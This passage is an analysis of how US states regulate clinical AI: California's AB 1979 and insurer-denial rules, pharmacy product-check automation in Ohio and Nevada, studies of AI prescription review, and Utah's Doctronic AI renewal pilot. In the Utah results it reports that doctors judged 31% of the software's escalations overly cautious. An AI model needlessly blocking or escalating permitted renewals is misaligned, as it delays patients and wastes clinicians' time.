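Hospitals argued that the bill would take away tools that already save lives. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, presented the California Hospital Association's case to the Assembly in May, citing early cancer detection and alerts that a patient is deteriorating. The association said the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces it. It also said hospitals could not remove AI functions from their electronic records without harming data quality and the exchange of information that the state requires. Scripps Health, a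 hospital group, objected that hospitals could not "ensure" that individual clinicians didn't rely solely on AI.

The California Medical Association said in the spring that the bill's March text would effectively prohibit using AI to assess patients, coordinate care and write notes, even when a physician directly supervised the tool and kept her own judgment. A coalition including America's Physician Groups and Kaiser Permanente said the bill placed rigid constraints on rapidly changing tools. It also objected that the definition of "clinical decision" had grown to include teaching patients about their condition. Senate health committee staff partly agreed, noting that the definition didn't mention treatment decisions.

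These objections were strong against the March version. They were weaker against the version of 23 April, which let hospitals use as much AI as they liked and required only that a professional think before approving. Scripps had a better point about that version, since a hospital can't observe a doctor's thoughts. But it can limit approvals per hour, read the logs, and insert known errors to see whether anyone catches them. Legislators changed both parts of the sentence. They could have answered Scripps and kept the goal by changing only one, to require reasonable steps towards *actual* judgment.

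The amendments won over some opponents. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) lists the association's final position as neutral, and the California Medical Association was no longer listed as an opponent by July. The California Radiological Society, Scripps Health and the health records company Epic were still listed as opponents in late August. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 15 in May and approved the final text 66 to 10.

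### Psychotherapy and biased software

Newsom vetoed a narrower bill, SB 903, which dealt only with psychotherapy. As legislative staff described it in the spring, the bill would have put the duty on therapists, who could have used AI for administrative and supplementary support but could not have let it make independent therapeutic decisions. They would have needed a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. The bill would also have barred companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it.

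The veto leaves a gap because AB 1979 does not cover all therapists' workplaces. The only private offices it covers are those of physicians, so a psychologist who practises alone appears to fall outside it. If she approved 60 AI-drafted treatment plans in an hour, only the ordinary rules of her profession would apply. Under SB 903, her licensing board could have asked whether the AI had made the therapeutic decisions. Companies selling therapy chatbots also avoid the proposed ban, although a 2025 law, AB 489, forbids AI systems from posing as licensed professionals.

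SB 503, which Newsom signed, addresses bias in clinical AI, a problem that more time per patient would not solve. In the version Senate staff described in July, the bill requires developers and users of clinical AI to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of biased results. The Assembly Committee on Health gives the example of an Optum tool that helped providers decide which patients needed extra care. The tool predicted costs instead of medical need. Because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients, the tool rated them as lower risk than equally ill white patients.

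A doctor reviewing one of these scores would have had little reason to object, since a moderately low score for a moderately ill patient looks plausible. The error became visible only when researchers compared large groups of patients. Reviewing recommendations one at a time is therefore a poor defence against bias. Even a doctor with unlimited time and complete freedom to disagree might approve all 60 without noticing the bias. Someone has to test the system's results as a whole, and SB 503 makes the organisations that have the data responsible for this.

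### Insurance denials

Health insurers often require a doctor to get approval before giving an expensive treatment. The insurer then decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to help assess requests and to approve them, but only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Washington's SB 5395 also allows AI to approve requests but not to deny them.

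The rule is a form of exception review in which a clinician examines only the proposed denials. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its software would approve 900 of them. Those 900 patients can go ahead immediately, and nobody checks their approvals for mistakes. A clinician examines the other 100 requests. If the software is wrong about 20 of them and the clinician catches 80% of those mistakes, 4 patients wrongly lose their treatment instead of 20.

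That asymmetry is easy to defend. A licensed doctor has already decided that the patient needs the treatment. Approving the request by software is consistent with her decision, but refusing it goes against her judgment, so another clinician should have to take responsibility for the refusal. Wrong approvals are still a problem, because some treatments are useless or harmful and everyone's premiums pay for them, but the patient's own doctor has at least considered those risks.

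Under AB 1979, a clinic may not let AI independently perform a licensed function, whether the result is to treat the patient or to send her home. That makes sense for a clinic, where the software's output may be the first clinical opinion on the patient.

According to the Assembly Committee on Health, SB 1120 also requires the software to take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances as her doctor presents them, and prohibits it from replacing the doctor's decision-making. An insurer therefore can't deny a longer hospital stay just because similar patients usually leave after five days.

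The rule's weak point is again the quality of the sign-off. A clinician who confirms 60 denials an hour has formally made each decision, and would get through the 100 proposed denials in less than two hours. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using simpler software, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In such a case, SB 1120 gives a regulator more grounds to find a breach than AB 1979 would, because it requires the reviewing clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. A log showing that the clinician never opened the file would be strong evidence of a breach.

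State rules like these also don't cover many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating the private Medicare plans that cover many older Americans and the health plans that big employers fund themselves. A class action accuses UnitedHealth of using algorithms instead of medical professionals to deny claims from patients in those Medicare plans, whom SB 1120 would not have protected.

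## Checking prescriptions and dispensed medicines in the pharmacy

Retail pharmacies are outside AB 1979, so who decides there depends on each state's pharmacy rules. In a typical American pharmacy, a prescription goes through five steps:

1. A technician enters the drug, dose and directions into the pharmacy's computer.
2. A pharmacist makes the clinical check, which asks whether the drug, the dose and the combination with other medicines suit the patient. American rules call this drug utilization review.
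3. A technician or a robot counts the pills into a vial and labels it.
4. A pharmacist makes the product check, which asks whether the vial holds what the label says.
5. Someone hands the vial to the patient, and a pharmacist offers advice.

The two checks catch different mistakes. Suppose a doctor prescribes a blood thinner to a woman who already takes a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. Even a perfect product check would approve the vial, because it holds what the doctor ordered. The clinical check is meant to catch the bleeding risk, but even if done perfectly, it would not detect that a technician had taken the 5 mg bottle instead of the 2 mg one.

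The product check is easier to automate than the clinical check because it has one right answer and a camera can capture nearly all the evidence. The clinical check may depend on the patient's kidney function, an old allergy or a medicine she buys without a prescription. Training data is also easier to collect for the product check. Lester and colleagues built their pill-recognition model from 432,734 photographs of filled vials, which a mail-order pharmacy's robot had taken and which were already linked to product codes. Experts would have to judge each prescription as suitable or unsuitable to build a dataset of that size for the clinical check.

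Some errors can pass both checks. If a technician types "daily" where the doctor wrote "weekly", the vial still matches its label, and the dose may look plausible. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Amazon Pharmacy that extracts the dose, frequency and other core parts of a prescription and assembles them into directions for the patient. During a trial in the working pharmacy, the number of errors that staff caught before the medicine went out fell by 33%.

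### Interaction alerts

Software has done part of the clinical check for decades. A typical program has a list of drug pairs that interact and shows an alert when both drugs in a pair appear in a patient's record. The rule is crude because it triggers an alert both for a patient starting a dangerous combination and for one who has taken the same two drugs safely for years under a specialist's supervision.

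Doctors and pharmacists see many alerts that don't matter. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which physicians ignored or overrode up to 95% of safety alerts.

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. If 5 of every 100 alerts matter, a pharmacist who overrides 95 may have made no mistakes, or she may have dismissed all five important ones. But someone who has clicked past 50 useless warnings will probably read the next one less carefully. To find out whether its alerts work, a hospital has to examine a sample of the overrides.

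### Language models that look for prescribing errors

A language model can read the diagnosis and notes along with the drug list, so in principle it could warn more selectively. Ong and colleagues tested this in Singapore by placing 91 prescribing errors in 40 complex, fictional hospital cases. The errors included wrong doses, harmful interactions, allergies, duplicated treatments and missing drugs. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with output from the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

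The pharmacists correctly identified 46% of the problems on their own and 61% with the model. The model alone had scored 51% in earlier testing, but only about a third of the problems it reported were real. With so few pharmacists, the differences in accuracy among these three approaches were not statistically significant.

The pharmacists caught fewer dosing errors with the model's help (43%) than alone (52%). Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and that the model was trained on general text, not current dosing guidelines. Pharmacist and model together caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, compared with 52% for the model alone.

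A Shanghai hospital got much stronger results on a simpler task. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 213 real outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which an expert panel had judged inappropriate. Most of those had a drug that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis, and the rest had wrong doses or duplicated treatments. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the prescriptions in two rounds, so that for each prescription one worked unaided and the other used a small open-source model. The system gave the model the official package insert for each drug.

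| Reviewer | Faulty prescriptions caught (of 62) | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged (of 151) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 | 5 |

The pharmacists with the model made the fewest errors, six compared with 15 for the model alone. They dismissed ten false alarms, which saves doctors from needless queries, but they also dismissed one real problem, the only faulty prescription that got through. The main safety argument for keeping a pharmacist is that she would catch what the model misses, but the study can't test this because the model missed nothing in this sample.

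The sample also contained no harmful drug interactions, which conventional alerts mostly exist to catch. The model may be weak on interactions. Even with the package inserts, it made false statements about 10 of the 213 prescriptions, and 8 of those concerned interactions. It had no access to patients' allergies, earlier medicines or laboratory results. More experienced pharmacists might also gain less from its help.

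Better software may still produce too many false alerts if prescribing errors are rare. In Shanghai, 29% of the prescriptions were faulty, so about 80% of the model's alerts were real. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share of real alerts would fall to 53% if 10% of prescriptions were faulty and to 35% if 5% were. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 9% if 1% were faulty, so pharmacists would correctly override roughly nine alerts in ten.

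The model also cut the average review time from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this to the pharmacists concentrating on prescriptions that the model had flagged, and warn that busy staff may give the others too little attention. Pharmacists could end up reviewing only flagged prescriptions without anyone having decided on that change. The researchers recommend regular audits of unflagged prescriptions.

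### Barcodes, photographs and AI advice

The most common automated product check uses barcodes. A technician scans the stock bottle, and the software compares its product code with the prescription. This catches a wrong bottle, but not wrong pills inside the right bottle, such as unused pills of another drug returned there by mistake.

The alternative is an image check, like the one Lester and colleagues tested at the University of Michigan. Pharmacists saw the program's assessment of the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line, and half also saw a chart of its confidence. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials with this help and 100 without it. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

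| Situation | No AI | AI verdict only | AI verdict and confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pills, AI rejects them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves them | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI approves them | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI rejects them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Correct advice helped pharmacists more than wrong advice hurt them. On these figures, the plain verdict would help pharmacists catch a larger share of misfilled vials as long as the program flagged more than about 30% of them. However, the unaided round used different vials, which may have been easier or harder, and the figures for wrong approvals are based on only two vials per pharmacist.

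The harm from false alarms was clearer. When the program rejected a correct vial, pharmacists were more likely to reject it too, and they took longer. Their decisions for these vials took 9.3 seconds on average with the plain verdict and 7.6 seconds with the confidence chart, compared with about five to eight seconds in the other situations. Pharmacists were never faster with the plain verdict than without AI, but they were faster with the confidence chart except when the program wrongly rejected a vial.

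In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of what appear to be the same 30 pharmacists. Those who saw the confidence chart spent longer looking at the photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of quicker decisions. Pharmacists still focused mainly on the photograph of the vial, and looked at it as often with AI as without it.

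The experiment also contained far more AI errors than a pharmacy would see. The program was right about 98.5% of the time on its full set of photographs, but the researchers included more of its mistakes in the experiment, which lowered its accuracy there to 79%. Pharmacists who rarely saw the program fail might trust it more and catch fewer of its errors.

An image-checking program's remaining errors tend to involve pills that are hard to tell apart. In an experiment reported in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) found that the program confused pills of the same colour and shape in 93% of its wrong predictions. A tired pharmacist is likely to confuse those too, unless she reads the imprint. A barcode scan doesn't depend on how pills look, so it is a useful addition to an image check.

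Kim and colleagues also tested a version of the program that intervened only when the pharmacist's decision contradicted its own, asking her to confirm or change her decision. This lets her check the vial independently first, but pharmacists lost more trust in the program when it wrongly challenged them. The difference was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale compared with advice shown from the start.

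Such challenges could be common in practice. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 vials are misfilled, that the program is right 98.5% of the time, and that pharmacists perform as they did without AI in the first experiment. The program would catch about 3 wrong medicines that the pharmacist had accepted, and would wrongly challenge about 14 correct approvals. That many false challenges seem acceptable for catching three wrong medicines, provided pharmacists keep taking challenges seriously even though most of them are wrong.

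### What Ohio reserves to the pharmacist

The Ohio Administrative Code's *Electronic product verification* (2026), in force since 19 August 2026, lets a pharmacist check a product on a screen instead of holding the vial. The pharmacist must work in an Ohio pharmacy under the same ownership, so a chain can have a pharmacist in one branch approve vials filled in another. The rule covers systems with or without AI, and a pharmacist must approve each product in either case.

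The pharmacist must see sharp colour images of the label, the full quantity of the drug and any markings on it. Staff must scan barcodes rather than type them in, unless the board accepts another method. If a technician overrides a system warning, a pharmacist must review and authorise the override before the medicine goes out. Once the pharmacist has approved the medicine, nobody may alter the contents or add anything except the lid or seal. For medicines that the pharmacy mixes itself, she can check the ingredients on screen but must inspect the finished product in person, presumably because a photograph can't show what has dissolved in a liquid.

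Five days before that rule took effect, the board published *Shared Services, Remote Pharmacy Functions, and Automated Distribution Systems* (2026), a larger package of eight proposed rules. One would renumber the electronic verification rule without significant changes. Another would let pharmacists do the clinical check from home, even from another state, if they hold a licence where they work and can reach the prescriber and the pharmacy's records. Technicians could also enter prescriptions from home, with a pharmacist fully responsible for their accuracy. According to a commentary on Mondaq, Ohio seems willing to let pharmacy functions be split between locations, but not accountability for them.

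The proposal on automated pharmacy systems goes furthest, as it would let a machine dispense medicines without a pharmacist checking each one, once a pharmacist had authorised the patient's prescription in the system. The pharmacist would still do the clinical check, but the machine would make the final decision on the product. The pharmacy would first have to pass a 45-day test in which pharmacists check everything the machine dispenses and find it at least 99.985% accurate.

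That allows 15 errors in 100,000. By comparison, Lester and colleagues cite a review that found dispensing errors in 1.5% of prescriptions at American community pharmacies, or 1,500 in 100,000, although that figure includes kinds of error a dispensing machine would not make. A small pharmacy could not reliably demonstrate such accuracy in 45 days. If its machine filled 100 prescriptions a day, it would have to fill all 4,500 without a mistake, and even then its true error rate could be about 67 in 100,000.

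After the test, pharmacists would check only a sample of prescriptions, at least 5% on smaller machines and 2% on machines that dispense more than 10,000 pills or other dosage units a day. If the machine selected the wrong drug, pharmacists would have to go back to checking every prescription until the pharmacy had found and fixed the cause.

The weakness is that random checks may take days to catch an error. Suppose a machine fills 1,000 prescriptions a day and someone loads a canister with the wrong drug, so that 1% of them are filled incorrectly. Pharmacists who check a random 20 a day have about an 18% chance of finding an error each day. On average it would take them five or six days, and by then over 50 patients would have received the wrong medicine. A machine repeats the same mistake until someone stops it, which is one reason to hold it to a stricter standard than a person. The proposal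 requires a pharmacist to verify each canister before loading, but waives this if the pharmacy uses a barcode or similar system that a pharmacist has validated and reviews every quarter.

Wisconsin tried a more cautious version in institutions such as hospitals. A 2019 emergency rule, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, let automated technology do the product check if a pharmacist had completed the clinical check and an authorised person would give the medicine to the patient. A nurse could still notice an unfamiliar pill, whereas a patient who collects a vial from a retail pharmacy often has nothing to compare it with.

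Ohio's eight rules are still proposals. The comment period closed on 30 September 2026, and the board has to approve rules for filing before they can go further. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy (2025) sent the current verification rule out for comment in December 2025, and the rule took effect a little over eight months later. At the same pace, the new package would take effect in late April 2027.

### Technicians who check other technicians

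Pharmacists handed some product checks to technicians before AI was good enough to do them. In a "tech-check-tech" programme, a pharmacist makes the clinical check, then one technician fills the order and a second, specially trained technician checks it. Hospitals adopted the practice first, mainly for single doses that a nurse would check again at the bedside.

In 2011 Adams, Martin and Stolpe reviewed 11 studies of pharmacy technicians checking dispensed medicines in the American Journal of Health-System Pharmacy. Technicians' checks were accurate 99.6% of the time on average, compared with 99.3% for pharmacists. The result makes sense because comparing a drug with its label takes care and training but little knowledge of pharmacology, and a technician with a single task may be interrupted less often.

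Those percentages can be high even when a checker catches no errors. If only 5 doses in 1,000 are wrong, a checker who approves everything is 99.5% accurate. Planting errors is a better test because it shows how many wrong doses each checker catches. Still, the studies gave regulators little reason to think that a pharmacist's licence made the product check safer.

In 2003 the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, the main professional body for hospital pharmacists, adopted a policy supporting these programmes, with suitable quality controls, so that pharmacists could spend more time on patient care. The same argument applies to machines. Tsai and colleagues estimate that verifying and dispensing medicines accounts for $38,823 to $62,117 of a pharmacist's annual salary, and note that a second technician is still expensive and makes mistakes.

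Letting technicians check medicines is only a partial precedent for letting software do it. A technician can notice a broken tablet or an odd smell without being told to look for it, and in many states a board can suspend her registration. A machine also won't give pharmacists more time with patients if the pharmacy's owner responds by cutting their hours.

### How many seconds a check gets

Nevada's pharmacy board has proposed minimum staffing levels based on the number of prescriptions a pharmacy fills. According to Mondaq's *Nevada's Proposed Pharmacy Staffing Rules Raise A Broader Question*, a pharmacy that expects to fill more than 250 in a day would generally need at least two pharmacists for most of its daytime hours.

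A pharmacist who fills 250 prescriptions in 12 hours has 173 seconds for each, and that time also has to cover phone calls, vaccinations and advice. Lester and colleagues cite studies in which pharmacists spent 30% to 48% of their time on verification, which would leave 52 to 83 seconds per prescription. The unaided pharmacists in Shanghai took about 65 seconds per drug for the clinical check alone, and the Michigan pharmacists needed several more seconds for the product check, so the two checks would just about fit.

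At 400 prescriptions a day, the allowance falls to between 32 and 52 seconds. An unaided pharmacist working at the Shanghai pace could no longer do both checks, but one with AI could, because the model cut the clinical check to about 31 seconds per drug. A pharmacy owner might conclude that one pharmacist is enough. That pharmacist would then depend on the software's flags to keep up, and would have no time for a patient whose record was incomplete.

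These figures are rough because a repeat prescription for a familiar patient takes much less time than a new one. The Mondaq article makes a similar objection to Nevada's threshold. A pharmacy with good automation and 275 routine prescriptions may be under less pressure than one with 200 that need mixing, counselling or calls to insurers. Independent pharmacies may also struggle to hire a second pharmacist.

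The pharmacist could instead decide when the pace is unsafe. California's AB 1286 lets the pharmacist in charge bring in more staff when the workload threatens patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mandatory Staffing Regulations Restructure Retail Immunizations*. Ohio's verification rule lets a pharmacist refuse to approve products on screen if she judges that the system, the staff or the pharmacy's processes endanger patients. This power is stronger than a right to reject individual vials, but she has to use it against her own employer. Nevada's proposal would protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns about staffing.

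Ohio's rule requires an electronic record of which pharmacist approved each product, and the pharmacy must keep the images for a year. After a mistake, an investigator could see the photograph that the pharmacist approved. The rule sets no minimum time for a check and doesn't require the pharmacy to record how long the pharmacist looked at the photograph.

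## AI prescription renewals in Utah

A licensed prescriber normally has to authorise a prescription before a pharmacist can check it. Utah is testing whether software can give that authorisation for renewals, in which a patient who already takes a medicine asks for more. The company involved is Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. On 6 January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the pilot had already gone live in December.

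### What the state waived

The pilot is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes specified rules for a company for a limited time and under supervision. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

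The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in its heading, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. During that time:

- Doctronic's software may authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription.
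- The Division will not take action against this as unlicensed practice.
- The software is exempt from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.
- The Division will not discipline a Doctronic clinician for relying on the software if all she does is appear as the named prescriber and she has no direct contact with the patient.

The protection for named prescribers is the most unusual of these. A doctor's name on a prescription normally means that she approved it, but under the agreement her name can appear on a renewal she has never seen.

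Other laws still apply, including privacy law and federal law, and patients keep their right to sue. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

### Which drugs the software can renew

The agreement covers 192 drugs, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Most are common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list also includes contraceptives and over-the-counter vitamins, but excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. The software may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

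The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, adds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug that can be unsafe for people with poor kidney function.

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to several drugs, and the memo proposed changes. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding and refer the case to a doctor if the patient reported any. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The state has since removed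 two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. Under the agreement, her request goes through six steps:

1. She opens Doctronic's web application, which must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. She creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
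2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it turns her away with an email address for technical support.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a service that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
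4. It asks why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.
6. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor reviews the software's approval. The renewal then goes to the pharmacy she chose, with a label showing that it came from an AI system.

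According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, most renewals take a few minutes.

The fourth step depends heavily on what the patient knows and remembers. Surescripts shows which medicines she collected, but not her blood pressure, her test results or what her doctor said at the last visit. If a recent blood test showed that her kidneys were failing and nobody had told her, the software would probably miss the problem.

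In the May memo, the office recommended that Doctronic ask each patient, on the first or second visit, to share medical records from another provider or accept a free telehealth visit. If a patient refuses both, the company would record the reason and could still renew the prescription. The office considered requiring either access to a full record or the telehealth visit before any renewal, but decided against it mainly because the requirement could shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

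The office argued that other ways of renewing a prescription rely on equally limited information. Telehealth doctors often renew medicines for patients they have never met, and doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission.

These comparisons are limited, as the office partly conceded. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her face to face. An emergency refill also covers only a temporary gap, whereas Doctronic is meant to replace the ordinary renewal. The office also argued that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. But the same memo included a proposal to require laboratory results for four drugs on the list: the three blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure.

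### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Who decides whether to renew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Doctor |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal has gone out | Software, unless it escalates the case |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Software, unless it escalates the case |

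In phase three, doctors would also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the system's overall performance once a year.

The agreement counts the first 250 by patient, referring twice to the first 250 patients and never to a count by drug class. Published accounts disagree on this point. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

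The drug list uses at least nine classes, so a count by class would require doctors to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance. With a single count of 250 patients, the software may start renewing some drugs alone before doctors have reviewed any renewals of them. If one patient in 500 takes a particular drug, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 250 does.

Sources also differ on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The agreement's requirement applies unless the office's director has amended the plan in writing.

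The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum scores. State officials have said the company must show "consistent safety" before phase two, which leaves them to decide whether it has met that standard.

Even a perfect record in phase one would not show that the software is safe enough to work alone. If none of 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The monthly samples in phase three could also miss problems. If the software handled 1,000 renewals in a month and got 10 wrong, a random 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them all about 35% of the time.

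In the latest report on Doctronic's progress, seven months after the announcement, Fierce Healthcare said the company was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service, or the state was keeping the company in phase one longer than the agreement requires. If the first 250 patients take at least seven months, the next 1,000 would take more than two years at the same pace. The agreement would expire before then, even with the extension, so Doctronic needs many more patients to reach phase three under the current terms.

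### The first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

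Each of these percentages has a different denominator, so it helps to convert them into numbers of requests. For every 1,000 requests, the results would be:

| Software's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |

Doctors therefore agreed with the software on about 85% of all requests. An unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient. The 65 renewals that a doctor wanted to hold back matter more, because in phase two they would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them.

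When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. So the second doctor agreed with the software's decision in about two-thirds of the cases the first had not approved.

The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each approved 91% of renewals at random, about 99% of renewals would get approval from at least one of them. Some of the first doctors' objections may well have been unnecessary, since doctors often disagree with each other, but the 91% figure better measures how often a single doctor, reviewing each case once, would approve the software's renewals.

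### What company doctors can establish

All these reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs good results to move to the next phase. Even honest reviewers may have been too lenient, because they were reviewing a decision the software had already made, which invites automation bias. They also judged that decision using information the software had gathered, so they may not have noticed if it had failed to ask about something important.

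The sample is also small. If the state has followed the patient count in the agreement, the results cover at most 250 patients, though some made several requests. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and escalated 70. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 87% to 95% for agreement with renewals and 58% to 80% for agreement with escalations.

The results provide some reassurance that the software's decisions were not wildly different from those of ordinary doctors, but they can't show how often reviewers miss its mistakes. To measure that, the company could plant requests that no doctor should approve. An outside reviewer with access to patients' full records could also find errors that a company doctor could not see. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review.

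About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had notified the office of a serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards in place greatly limited the danger to typical users.

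The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Supporters of the pilot often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost and side effects, but faster renewals can help only patients who would otherwise run out. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way, but the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group.

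Because doctors found many of the software's escalations too cautious, Doctronic could also "tune the system" to approve more requests, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare. That would save some patients a wait, but the software could also approve more renewals that a doctor would have held back. The 91% figure predates any such change. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the software less cautious.

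### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked on 20 April for the programme to be "immediately suspended pending further discussion", in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that a licensed practitioner has to make, because each one requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it argued that people with medical backgrounds must review such proposals first. It also warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients.

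The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Division and the AI office replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. The state denied any financial interest in the outcome. It reminded the board that its role was advisory and said the board should have acted in a public meeting instead of by letter. It also invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

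The state's main reason for refusing holds only in phase one. Once renewals go out before a doctor has seen them, the state can no longer rely on a doctor's approval to show that the programme is safe, and the board's objection would apply in full.

But the board compared Doctronic with an ideal renewal. If the office's description of doctors working through queues of requests is right, many patients already get renewals without a proper reassessment. Software that asks every patient about side effects might do better than a hurried doctor who asks nothing, or worse if the doctor would have noticed an abnormal test result in the patient's record.

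Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised similar concerns in May, telling the AI office that renewals often need individual judgment about new side effects, overdue tests and other medicines. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a March commentary on the pilot, adds that doctors may lose a chance to find other health problems, because they use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in. The agreement limits this loss by capping the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician, in person or by telehealth.

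Doctors who wrote the original prescriptions cannot keep their patients out of the programme. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, told the board that the choice belongs to the patient. Fierce Healthcare reports that Boyd has since set up a joint working group with the board.

### What the pharmacist still has to check

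The agreement waives rules for Doctronic's software and its named prescribers, but not for pharmacists. Pharmacists who receive an AI renewal must still make the clinical and product checks, as for any other prescription. If they have concerns, they can refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and the company must give them a direct way to do so.

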